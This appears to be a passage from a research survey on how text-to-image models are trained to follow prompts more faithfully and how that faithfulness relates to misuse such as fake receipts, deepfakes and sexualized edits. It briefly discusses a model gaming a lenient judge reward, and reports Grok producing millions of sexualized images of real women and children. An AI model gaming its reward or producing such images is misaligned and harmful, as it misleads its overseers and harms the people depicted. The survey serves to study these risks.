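Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" and the group has only four images. One is fully correct and scores 1.0. Another has four pigs and a third has brown pigs, so each scores 0.8. The last has a sheep but no pigs and scores 0.2. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, which gives advantages of +1.0, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. The picture with four pigs beats the average, so training makes the model slightly more likely to produce images like it. Later, when most of the model's attempts are fully correct, an image with the same mistake will score below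 the average, and training will make such images less likely. If all the images get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The choice of reward determines which qualities of the images improve. Many developers have used preference rewards, models trained to predict which of two images people will like better. One of these, HPSv3, was trained on about a million human comparisons, made under guidelines that covered both beauty and faithfulness. When Ban's team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps, the HPSv3 score rose by 33% and faithfulness fell by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% but did not improve the preference scores.

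Combining two rewards is awkward if they vary by different amounts. If preference scores in a group differ by several points and checklist scores by a few tenths, their sum mostly reflects preference. Ban's team therefore calculated a separate advantage for each reward and added these together:

A = (r_checklist − μ_checklist)/σ_checklist + (r_preference − μ_preference)/σ_preference

With PickScore as the preference reward, this raised FLUX.1 [dev]'s faithfulness by 10.5% and its PickScore by 3.5%, relative to their starting values. The checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The separate normalisation probably contributed little to the gain, since it beat a simple weighted sum only 51.3% of the time in a direct comparison.

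The next table shows how the trained models did on Arena-T2I Hard, the benchmark of long user requests.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| Four preference rewards together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| Ordinary training on the model's best images | 0.351 | 0.492 |
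| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.529 |

HPSv3 made one model less faithful and the other slightly more faithful, so the 14% loss isn't a general effect of training on preferences. The combined reward did best on both models. A simpler method, in which the model generates eight images per prompt and trains on the best one, achieved more than half of the gain on FLUX.1 [dev] but only about 30% on Stable Diffusion.

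### A reward without annotations

Checklists need a language model to write the questions, and preference rewards need human comparisons. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, use neither. They show the generated image to a vision-language model, add the instruction "Describe this image in detail", and calculate how probable the original prompt would be as the answer:

reward = (1/N) × Σ log P(tokenₜ | image, instruction, earlier tokens)

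N is the number of tokens in the prompt. The vision-language model generates no text, so the result involves no random sampling. Each group contains eight images for one prompt, and words equally predictable from all eight cancel out when the software subtracts the group's average.

One wrong detail changes the reward only slightly. If an extra pig lowers the probability of "three" from 0.9 to 0.3 in a 300-token prompt, and nothing else changes, the reward falls by about 0.004. That is still enough to rank the image below an otherwise identical one. When Liu and colleagues instead asked the same vision-language model to write a score, it often gave every image in the group the same score. Training on those scores did not improve results on the researchers' own test of detailed prompts.

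Training with PromptEcho raised the open model Z-Image's overall GenEval score from 0.75 to 0.82. Its score for attribute binding rose from 0.59 to 0.73 and for counting from 0.75 to 0.85. Qwen-Image-2512's overall score rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The training did not use GenEval's detector, so these gains are more convincing than the larger ones on the team's own test, whose captions came from the same source as the training prompts. In a separate experiment on shopping posters, the share of images with every character correct rose from 68% to 75%.

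The method still depends on what the vision-language model can detect in an image. Rewards from a version with 8 billion parameters led to less improvement than rewards from one with 32 billion. The method also can't use step-by-step reasoning, because the vision-language model never writes an answer.

### Scores after training

A score becomes weaker evidence of faithfulness once developers train a model on it, because training favours any image the judge model accepts, even wrongly. A model trained on the answers of a lenient judge, such as Qwen3-VL-32B, could raise its score by making more of the errors that the judge misses. Ban and colleagues warn that testing a model on the reward it was trained on mainly measures how well it fits that reward.

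This applies to their 10.5% gain in training reward on new prompts. Using new prompts rules out memorisation but not exploitation of the judge. The improvement on Arena-T2I Hard is better evidence because a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the images, though it used the same kind of checklist. In human votes the team collected for the Stable Diffusion version, people preferred the model trained on both rewards to the untrained one in 55.9% of comparisons. This is a modest lead, and it reflects overall preference as well as faithfulness.

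### Harmless and harmful instructions

Most of these methods do not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A model trained on detailed captions learns to connect words with pictures, whatever the words describe. Checklists measure whether the image matches the prompt, and PromptEcho's formula contains only the image, the instruction to describe it and the prompt. Ban and colleagues drew their training prompts from the same filtered pool as their benchmark, so their results don't show whether the gains carry over to harmful prompts.

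ImageReward, one of the preference rewards Ban's team tested, is a partial exception. Its annotators rated images for harmlessness as well as for quality and match with the prompt. But the reward combines all three into one number, and the team did not measure whether training on it made harmful images less common.

Rewriting prompts is a more direct way to treat requests differently. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT rewrote prompts partly to make them comply with the company's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI also used refusals, blocklists and image classifiers. The rewriting could change harmless requests too, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes when the user hadn't asked for any.

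## Which kinds of misuse depend on following detailed prompts?

People who want a deceptive picture usually need it to show something specific, such as a certain sum on a receipt or a certain politician in handcuffs. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to generate images in March 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) named instruction following as one of three abilities that "pose new risks", along with photorealism and the ability to transform an existing image. The company wrote that following detailed instructions and rendering text and diagrams brought "both utility and risk that is distinct from earlier models". It concentrated on risks beyond those its older generators already posed.

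A year later, OpenAI gave a different reason for concern about ChatGPT Images 2.0. It listed better instruction following among the model's improvements but linked the risk of "more convincing deepfakes" to heightened realism. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, contains an almost identical warning. Realism and faithfulness are separate, so these later warnings don't show that closer prompt-following makes deepfakes worse. But a convincing deepfake needs both, because it has to show the right person and pass for a photograph.

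### False documents

Legible text is most directly connected to misuse, because a false receipt, certificate or screenshot consists mostly of words and numbers. In *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and software recognise AI-generated documents of this kind. When they built their test set, GPT Image 2 was the only model they found that could reliably produce documents with a convincing, consistent layout. Other models were probably nearly as capable, given how well Nano Banana Pro handled Ban and colleagues' text-heavy prompts in the same month, June 2026.

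The best figures on actual use come from expense fraud. AppZen, which sells software for checking employees' expenses, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it caught in March 2025, the month OpenAI released its new image generator. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AI accounted for about 14% of fraudulent documents by September. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* puts AI's share of fake receipts at 70.8% by mid-May 2026.

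These figures don't show that expense fraud has grown. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that people generally relied on templates from dubious websites before AI, so AI may mostly have replaced an older tool. AppZen's co-founder told Treasury News Network that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. The sums are small too. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), 745 employees at 174 companies submitted 1,471 AI-generated receipts totaling $148,143. That is about $100 each, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates.

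AppZen can count only the fakes it detects. In a survey for Emburse, another expense-software company, 40% of US employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt, including 6% who had recreated a lost one. The survey result and AppZen's figures are hard to reconcile unless most fakes escape detection or the survey overstates the problem. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

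AppZen's co-founder believes that employees deliberately keep amounts below the automatic approval limit. If so, many of these receipts need to be readable but don't need to convince a person. The model has to get the date, merchant and total right, but a slightly wrong logo may not matter.

False credentials can also support other crimes. Fortune (2025) reported in September that a suspected North Korean hacking group had used ChatGPT to create an image of a South Korean military identity card for a phishing attack. Genians, a South Korean security company, said the email linked to malware instead of including a real image. The card's exact details would therefore have made little difference if the target clicked before looking at it closely, as might have happened.

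Technical diagrams need accurate text as well. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with requests for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological or chemical substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a limited number of the results were accurate enough to potentially help. This risk depends partly on faithfulness, since a garbled diagram is no use, but it depends more on whether the system can supply dangerous details that are missing from the prompt. A person who already had those details would have little need for the picture.

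OpenAI tested the 2.5 models differently, by having them answer questions from its language model tests by drawing an image that showed their working and a final answer. It graded only the final answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, but the company applied the same precautions anyway.

### What makes a false document credible

Yang and colleagues divide the credibility of a false document into two parts. "Credible form" means that the image looks like it came from an official or professional source, such as a government notice or a news page. "Credible circulation" means that it shows signs of having been handled by ordinary people, such as the shadow at the edge of a scan or the glare on a photographed screen. A model has to follow instructions about both the document's contents and its apparent history.

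Real cases include both parts. Treasury News Network describes employees adding forged scanning marks to fake receipts. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a fake picture of him in custody had what looked like a television news ticker, which made it look like a photograph of a screen. EBU Spotlight, a fact-checking network of European broadcasters, notes in *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* that someone had also added a date stamp and a grainy effect.

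Yang and colleagues used GPT Image 2 to generate 600 fake documents in English and Chinese, 100 in each of six categories: media pages, official notices, app and website screens, records such as receipts and certificates, charts and dashboards, and exam papers and other school records. They discarded images with missing or unreadable text or the wrong layout, so the set includes only images that followed their instructions, and the results don't show how often the model failed. A second set contained 450 real images of the same kinds.

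The table shows the percentage of images that each detector labelled as AI-generated. The people were 20 university students, who saw 100 images from each set. Five students judged each image.

| Detector | False documents | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 vision-language models | 31.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 86.3 | 79.6 |
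| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2 | 0.9 |
| One student | 60.2 | 35.8 |
| Majority of five students | 63.0 | 27.0 |

Both columns matter, because Llama caught the most fakes of any detector in the table only by labelling almost everything as AI-generated. The students did better than chance but rejected more than a third of the real images. Outside an experiment, people don't usually expect half of the documents they see to be fake, so they may be less suspicious and miss more fakes. They would also have context that the students lacked, such as who sent the document and whether they were expecting it.

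The vision-language models often treated a professional appearance as evidence that a document was real. When they missed a fake, 66.1% of their explanations mentioned an orderly layout or template, and 61.1% mentioned the look of a screenshot or app. Yang and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not describe what caused its answer.

Signs that a document had been passed around had mixed effects on detection. Compared with documents that had a clean digital appearance, the commercial vision-language models were 11.1 percentage points less likely to catch those that looked like a photographed screen, but 9.4 points more likely to catch those that looked like a fax. Hive AI, a specialised detector, caught 95.3% of the imitation screen photographs and 76.5% of the clean images. This may be because GPT Image 2 had drawn the glare and reflections itself, which gave the detector more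 to find. EBU Spotlight's journalists say AI is harder to detect in a photograph of a screen, and that may still be true of real photographs of screens.

In one test, Hive AI caught 78% of the fakes in the category that includes receipts, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 90%, so PYMNTS goes too far in suggesting that the image of an AI-generated receipt contains nothing to detect. All the fakes came from one generator, and detectors may do worse on others. The test also didn't measure whether anyone would act on the false claims, which would be better evidence of harm than failure to spot an AI image.

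### Staged events

A false news picture has to show the right people and objects in the right arrangement. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while engineers inspected it, delaying 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The engineers found the bridge intact. The hoax depended on the location, because a picture of a collapsed bridge somewhere else would hardly have stopped these trains.

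A model may not have produced the scene of the damaged bridge from a detailed description. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) calls the picture an AI-edited photo. If so, the bridge came from an existing photograph and AI only had to add the damage. Two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's origin was still unverified and that AI was only suspected.

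Other scenes need much less detail. Major British news outlets published two pictures of earthquake damage in Afghanistan that AI had probably created or edited, according to *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Both showed ruined buildings with mountains and a moonlit sky behind them, and one also showed small groups of people. Few readers would know the place well enough to notice if a building was wrong. The outlets removed the pictures after Full Fact contacted them.

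Exact composition also matters for hateful pictures, because their parts may be harmless separately. Pictures of a group of people or of an animal are harmless, but a picture that presents the people as animals can be hateful. The setting of a symbol also matters. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings, so the same symbol could be acceptable in a museum case but not on a banner at a rally.

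A model that draws all the parts of a hateful scene but gets the relation between them wrong will often spoil the message. The best models of 2025 were still much weaker at positions and actions than at objects. Progress on relations could therefore make possible some hateful scenes that earlier models would have accidentally gotten wrong. This progress matters less for people who can combine pictures themselves, which ordinary photo-editing software has long made possible.

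### Pictures of real people

A name in the prompt may be enough to produce a picture of a well-known person. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that its new image generator could often depict a public figure from text alone. It had tried to block all such pictures with DALL·E, but it allowed the new generator to depict adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let people opt out.

The fake pictures of Maduro show how useful the ability to follow detailed prompts can be during breaking news, when no real photographs are available. Lakić (2026) reports in *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro’s Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets* that AI-generated images of his arrest spread on the day of his capture and that numerous news sites republished them. Tuquero (2026) reports in *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* that an X user said he had made one of the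 images with AI. It showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, but the agents in authentic pictures were dressed differently.

Better prompt-following would not have corrected the clothes, because the public had not yet seen the real ones. The mistake doesn't seem to have limited the picture's spread. Pustina (2026), in *This viral image of President Maduro’s arrest is AI-generated*, treated the initials of the US Drug Enforcement Administration on a vest as a sign that the image was fake, but they may not have been a mistake. EBU Spotlight points out that the official photograph President Trump later released also appears to show an agent from that organisation.

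Putting a name in the prompt won't produce a likeness of most private people, because the model hasn't learned what they look like. A written description can specify glasses and curly hair, but thousands of people would match it. Someone who wants a deceptive sexual image of a classmate or colleague will therefore usually start with a photograph.

Starting in late December 2025, users asked Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to alter photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual positions. In nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, including at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

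The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The center did not look at the prompts, so its estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its definition of "sexualized" included people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, and is broader than most legal definitions of sexual abuse material.

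These requests needed only a picture and a few words, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The model had to carry out one short instruction and keep the face recognisable. Text-to-image benchmarks such as GenEval 2 start from text alone, so they don't test this skill, and a model's score on them is a poor guide to how easily people could misuse it in this way. Editing has also improved. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Images 2.5 keeps more of the original details when a user changes a picture's setting or style.

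### Several pictures of one event

If there is only one picture of a dramatic event, people may wonder why nobody else photographed it. Several pictures that agree can look like independent confirmation, even if one person made them all. To produce them from text, a model has to keep the same face, clothes, vehicles and weather while changing the viewpoint. Most of the benchmarks described earlier score images one at a time, so they don't measure this consistency.

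Fake slideshows appeared soon after Maduro's capture. EBU Spotlight examined one on Instagram in which US agents seemed to be leading him around an airfield. The pictures had a higher resolution than the first fake and looked as if a photographer working for the US authorities had taken them. Google's detection tool found SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in every picture. The uploader's profile described them as an AI professional, which gave viewers a reason to doubt the pictures.

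Making such a set has become easier now that ChatGPT Images 2.0, in its thinking mode, can generate multiple images from a single prompt. OpenAI presents this as a new feature and doesn't list it as a separate risk. But more pictures also give a fact-checker more to compare. If Maduro's jacket had five buttons in one view and four in another, the slideshow would be weaker evidence than a single image.

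### How accuracy adds up

As with long benchmark prompts, a small improvement in accuracy on each requirement can greatly increase the chance of a flawless picture. For a false document with 30 independent requirements, that chance is 21% if accuracy on each requirement is 95%, and 74% if it is 99%.

Forgers can try more than once, so the chance of success over several attempts may be more relevant. The table compares the chance of success for one image and for ten, assuming that every requirement and every attempt is independent. The last column shows the chance for one image when only five requirements matter.

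| Accuracy on each requirement | One image, 30 requirements | At least one of ten images, 30 requirements | One image, 5 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| 90% | 4% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 21% | 91% | 77% |
| 99% | 74% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Someone willing to make ten images and pick the best gets most of the benefit before the model reaches 95% accuracy. After that, higher accuracy mainly saves time. It matters more to someone producing hundreds of different receipts without checking them, because the success rate per image determines how many are usable.

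Repeated attempts at an image aren't really independent. If a model consistently draws a certain badge wrong, it may get the badge wrong in all ten of ten attempts. But a forger can correct one bad detail by editing the picture, which is often quicker than generating it again.

The last column may better represent most deceptions. A viewer who glances at a picture on a phone checks a few details at most, and a model with 85% accuracy will get five details right in nearly half of its images. An investigator who compares an invoice with the supplier's real ones will check many more. Closer prompt-following therefore helps most with deceptions that must survive careful inspection.

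### Misleading without a faithful image

Real photographs with false captions still mislead many people, and this kind of deception doesn't require an image generator. After Maduro's capture, social media users shared a picture that supposedly showed him with a bag over his head beside an American soldier. According to *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* (Chopra, 2026), it actually showed the capture of Saddam Hussein in 2003. Trump shared a video that supposedly showed Venezuelans celebrating in their underwear, but the people in it were students at a Californian university.

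NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, identified seven false or misleading images and videos about the operation. Together they received more than 14 million views on X in under two days. That total includes both AI-generated material and real footage presented in a false context, so it doesn't show which reached more people.

Some of the AI pictures added false details to a true story. Maduro really was in US custody, and a NewsGuard analyst told Chopra that many of the images did not drastically distort the facts. The analyst also said that such images are harder for fact-checkers to expose because they are close to reality. These images probably do less harm than a picture that convinces people of an event that never happened, such as the collapse of the Lancaster bridge.

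Reaching an audience can be a greater barrier to harm than making a picture. Grok replied to requests in public on a large social network, so a user could create a sexualized image and publish it in one step. Vergnolle stresses this combination of image generation and social media's reach, and argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, should have helped prevent the scandal. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026.

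Limits on distribution do little against images meant for one recipient. A fake receipt only has to reach an accounts department, and a false identity card only has to reach the target of a phishing email. A sexual image can do serious harm even if its maker sends it only to the victim as a threat. For receipts, PYMNTS recommends checking each claim against card records, which can show that no purchase took place, however exact the image is.

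## Do models that follow prompts better produce more harmful images?

Once a system has accepted a harmful request, a model that follows prompts more closely is, almost by definition, more likely to produce the harmful image. It is harder to tell whether such models produce more harmful images overall, because they may also refuse more requests and may have different training images.

### Acceptance, faithfulness and usability

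Three things have to happen before a harmful request produces a usable harmful image. The system has to accept the request, the image has to show what the request asked for, and the result has to be good enough for its purpose. The overall chance is the product of three probabilities:

P(usable harmful image) = P(accepted) × P(faithful, if accepted) × P(usable, if faithful)

An image can follow its prompt faithfully and still be unusable. A fake receipt, for example, may show the requested merchant, date and total but look too artificial for any accounts department to accept.

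The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to 1,000 harmful requests. The weak model never refuses, but it follows the prompt only 20% of the time, and half of those images are usable. The strong model refuses 60% of requests and follows the prompt for 90% of the rest, and 80% of those images are usable.

| | Weak model | Strong model | Weak model's refusals, strong model's drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
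| Requests accepted | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Faithful images | 200 | 360 | 900 |
| Usable harmful images | 100 | 288 | 720 |

The weak model would look much safer in a test that counts harmful images, although it has no safeguards. If its developer improved only how well it draws, the count would rise from 100 to 720. The result also depends on whether refusals are included. The strong model produces a usable harmful image for 29% of requests, but 72% of the images it makes are usable and harmful, so it will look worse in a study that leaves out refusals.

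*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five models that combine language understanding and image generation, all with external safeguards switched off. The researchers took 50 unsafe prompts with complicated wording from an online forum and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images, such as meaningless patterns or garbled lettering, for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. The similar rates suggest that the model couldn't interpret the prompts, rather than that it was blocking unsafe content internally. OpenAI's moderation software classed 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. The five models that combine understanding and generation damaged at most 5.5% of their images.

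Changing the prompts' language had a similar effect. On one set of unsafe English prompts, the software classed 28% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images as unsafe. When Leng and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese, the figure fell to zero, because the model produced damaged or unrelated pictures.

Forum posts are an unusual test because people don't write them to describe pictures. On GenEval's short, plain prompts, people accepted 77% of the same model's images as correct. So the model's apparent safety on the forum prompts wouldn't stop a user from producing harmful images with clearly written prompts.

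Some studies count refusals and harmless images together, so their results don't show whether a model refused a request or tried and failed to draw it. *UniSAFE* (2026) counts them separately. None of the open models in its tests refused unsafe requests. GPT-5 gave more non-harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's were refusals.

Usability can also change which model looks worst. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had people rate 1,500 images from five open models. For requests for sexually explicit pictures, FLUX.1 [dev] produced what was requested 66% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 36%. For harmful stereotypes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the highest rate, at 66%, followed by the next model at 46%. Each of these rates is based on about 50 images, so small differences mean little.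 But raters found 30.9% of FLUX.1 [dev]'s harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's. A demeaning caricature can cause harm without looking like a photograph, but a false news picture usually has to look like one to deceive people.

A model can also fail to follow a harmful request and still produce a harmful image, which the formula leaves out. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested requests about self-harm, raters saw self-harm in 34.5% of the images and violence in 71.9%.

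### Images made for a harmful purpose

The closest link between faithfulness and harm comes from *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026). The benchmark covers images that are dangerous because of what they help people do, such as a leaflet with bad medical advice, even if nothing in the picture is shocking. Its 669 requests span ten subject areas, from financial fraud to health, and five uses: guiding a harmful action, fabricating evidence, imitating an app or conversation, borrowing an institution's authority, and promoting something harmful. AI agents drafted the requests, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five human reviewers accepted.

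They sent the requests to 11 image generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. Three AI judges scored each image from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, how fully it showed the requested harmful content, and how well it would serve the harmful purpose. The table lists the models in order of faithfulness.

| Model | Refusal rate (%) | Faithfulness | Harmful content shown | Usability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
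| GPT Image 2 | 5.38 | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54 | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05 | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 3.59 | 4.55 | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84 | 4.39 | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99 | 4.33 | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54 | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94 | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.69 | 4.01 | 3.93 | 3.67 |
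| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90 | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45 | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

Across the 11 models, faithfulness has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the score for harmful content and 0.95 with usability.

GPT Image 2, the most faithful model, also refused the most requests, but not nearly enough to offset its greater ability to depict harmful content. Zhu and colleagues report that 94.6% of its images scored above 4 for harmful content, compared with 16.6% of Wan 2.7 Image's. GPT Image 2 would have had to refuse more than 80% of requests to produce no more of these images per request than Wan. The cut-off at 4 exaggerates the gap, since the models' average scores are 4.93 and 3.68, but a refusal rate of 5% would be too low to close it on any reasonable measure.

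The refusal rates may not carry over to real requests. The agent that wrote the prompts was instructed to replace dangerous details or personal identifiers with placeholders, and some systems might refuse a request that included the real details. An image could also get the maximum score of 5 for harmful content with the placeholders still in it, so a 5 doesn't mean the image contained working instructions.

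Zhu and colleagues compared individual images to find out which aspects of faithfulness mattered most, adjusting for differences between models and between prompts. The accuracy and legibility of text and data correlated most strongly with harmful content, at 0.44. Structure and layout correlated most strongly with usability, at 0.43 overall, 0.50 for images that guide an action and 0.53 for imitation apps and conversations. Whether the image took the right general form, such as a poster or a certificate, mattered little, probably because nearly every model got that right.

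False evidence was the least usable of the five kinds of image, with an average of 3.57, and promotional material was the most usable, with 4.09. All five scored between 4.50 and 4.63 for harmful content. False evidence was probably less usable because it has to be consistent. A certificate is poor evidence if its figures contradict its conclusion, while a poster with one wrong detail is still usable. Further gains in accuracy would probably improve the usability of false evidence the most.

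To test whether a chatbot's text could be as useful as the images, the researchers took 100 requests, removed the instructions about appearance and rewrote the rest as plain text. Five trained raters scored the text and the image in sessions a week apart. They rated the images as more useful for all five harmful purposes, with the widest gaps for fabricated evidence and imitation apps. Plain text was unlikely to do well on those two because they depend on looking like a real record or screen. The raters judged only apparent usefulness, and nobody tested whether the images deceived anyone or changed what people did.

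### How much of the correlation is built in?

An image can be faithful to a harmful prompt only if it shows the harmful thing the prompt asks for. The score for harmful content is therefore close to a second faithfulness score, limited to the dangerous parts of the prompt. The correlation of 0.96 between the two scores is partly a result of how Zhu and colleagues defined them.

Usability is more distinct from faithfulness. The judges were told that a rough image may serve a harmful purpose well and that a polished one may be useless. But the same three judges gave all the scores for the same images, so a judge that favors clean, legible pictures may score them higher on everything. Illegible text also lowers both faithfulness and usability.

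Human ratings only partly support the judges' scores. On 300 images, the judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with human scores, so human raters saw the differences too. But each human rater also scored an image on all three measures, so a good general impression of the image could have raised all three human scores, just as it could have raised the judges'.

The small number of models is another weakness, especially since they come from only five companies. OpenAI's two models are near the top of the table and Alibaba's two are at the bottom. Other differences between the companies, such as their training data, could therefore produce much of the correlation.

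Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. Google's four models rank in the same order on all three scores, from Nano Banana Pro at the top to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at the bottom. OpenAI's newer model scores higher than its older one on all three, and Wan 2.7 Image Pro scores higher than the basic version. ByteDance is the exception, since Seedream 5.0 Lite is slightly more faithful than Seedream 4.5 but scores lower on both measures of harm.

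A cleaner test would use faithfulness scores from harmless prompts and different judges. Three of the 11 models have automatic scores on GenEval 2: 81 for GPT Image 2, 59 for Nano Banana Pro and 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The three models rank in the same order on both harm scores, though with only three models, a single harm score would match the GenEval 2 order by chance one time in six. The match is weaker on Arena-T2I Hard, the set of long user requests. Nano Banana Pro is clearly more faithful than GPT-Image-1.5 there but scores slightly lower on both measures of harm, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is again the lowest of the three on faithfulness and both harm measures. Independent scores thus support the large differences in the table better than the small ones.

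This comparison assumes that a model's skill at following prompts carries over from harmless prompts to harmful ones. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They scored images with ImageReward, which only partly measures faithfulness. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored higher on four kinds of harmful prompt than on harmless ones, and lower only on sexually explicit prompts. All five models scored lower on those, so the skill seems to carry over less well to explicit prompts.

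### Eight open models

Researchers can run open models without a company's checks on prompts and outputs, so refusals don't affect the comparison. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of risk, including violence, crime, copyrighted characters and political figures. Each model made two images per prompt, and a vision-language model with a description of what to look for judged whether they showed the intended risk. The risk ratio is the share of prompts for which at least one image did.

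The table lists the models from least to most capable, as ranked by HiDream's developers, and shows the risk ratio for all categories combined and for three individual categories.

| Model | All categories | Explicit sexual content | Drug crime | Theft and robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.741 | 0.727 |
| PixArt-alpha | 0.774 | 0.208 | 0.829 | 0.864 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.807 | 0.849 |
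| FLUX | 0.889 | 0.955 | 0.911 | 0.879 |
| CogView4 | 0.881 | 0.760 | 0.980 | 0.856 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.923 | 0.834 | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.932 |
| HiDream | 0.903 | 0.781 | 0.994 | 0.955 |

The rank correlation between capability and the overall risk ratio, calculated from this table, is about 0.81. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are riskier because they follow instructions better. A picture of a theft, for example, has to show the right relation between people and objects, and a picture of a logo often needs legible text. The study didn't measure instruction-following separately, so this explanation is a reasonable interpretation, not a result.

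The choice of prompts favours Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, because the researchers ran the candidate prompts through these two models and dropped those whose images didn't show the intended risk. Stable Diffusion 3 then had the highest overall risk ratio and FLUX the third highest. Leaving both out raises the correlation to about 0.94, so they don't create the trend by themselves. But the filter could still favour capable models in general, because it removed prompts that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX couldn't draw and kept those that only a weaker model would get wrong.

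The overall risk ratios also fall in a fairly narrow range, with the lowest at 0.774. Making two images per prompt narrows the range further because each model has two chances to produce a harmful image. If the two attempts were independent, the risk ratios would correspond to success rates of about 52% to 72% for a single image.

Capability matters much more for some categories than others. Its rank correlation with the risk ratio is about 0.90 for drug crime and 0.88 for theft, but only 0.10 for explicit sexual content. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest and least capable model, scored highest on explicit content, at 0.976, while the more capable PixArt-alpha scored 0.208. Zhang and colleagues noticed that PixArt-alpha's images often didn't match explicit prompts, in a way that looked like deliberate suppression, and they saw similar signs in Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. A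 more capable model can therefore produce fewer harmful images of a particular kind if its developers have worked to suppress them. The developers of these models seem to have concentrated on sexual images and left most other categories alone.

### Training data as a rival explanation

A model trained on many violent pictures may generate violent images more readily, however well it follows prompts in general. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues studied this effect in *No Safe Dose* (May 2026). Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models.

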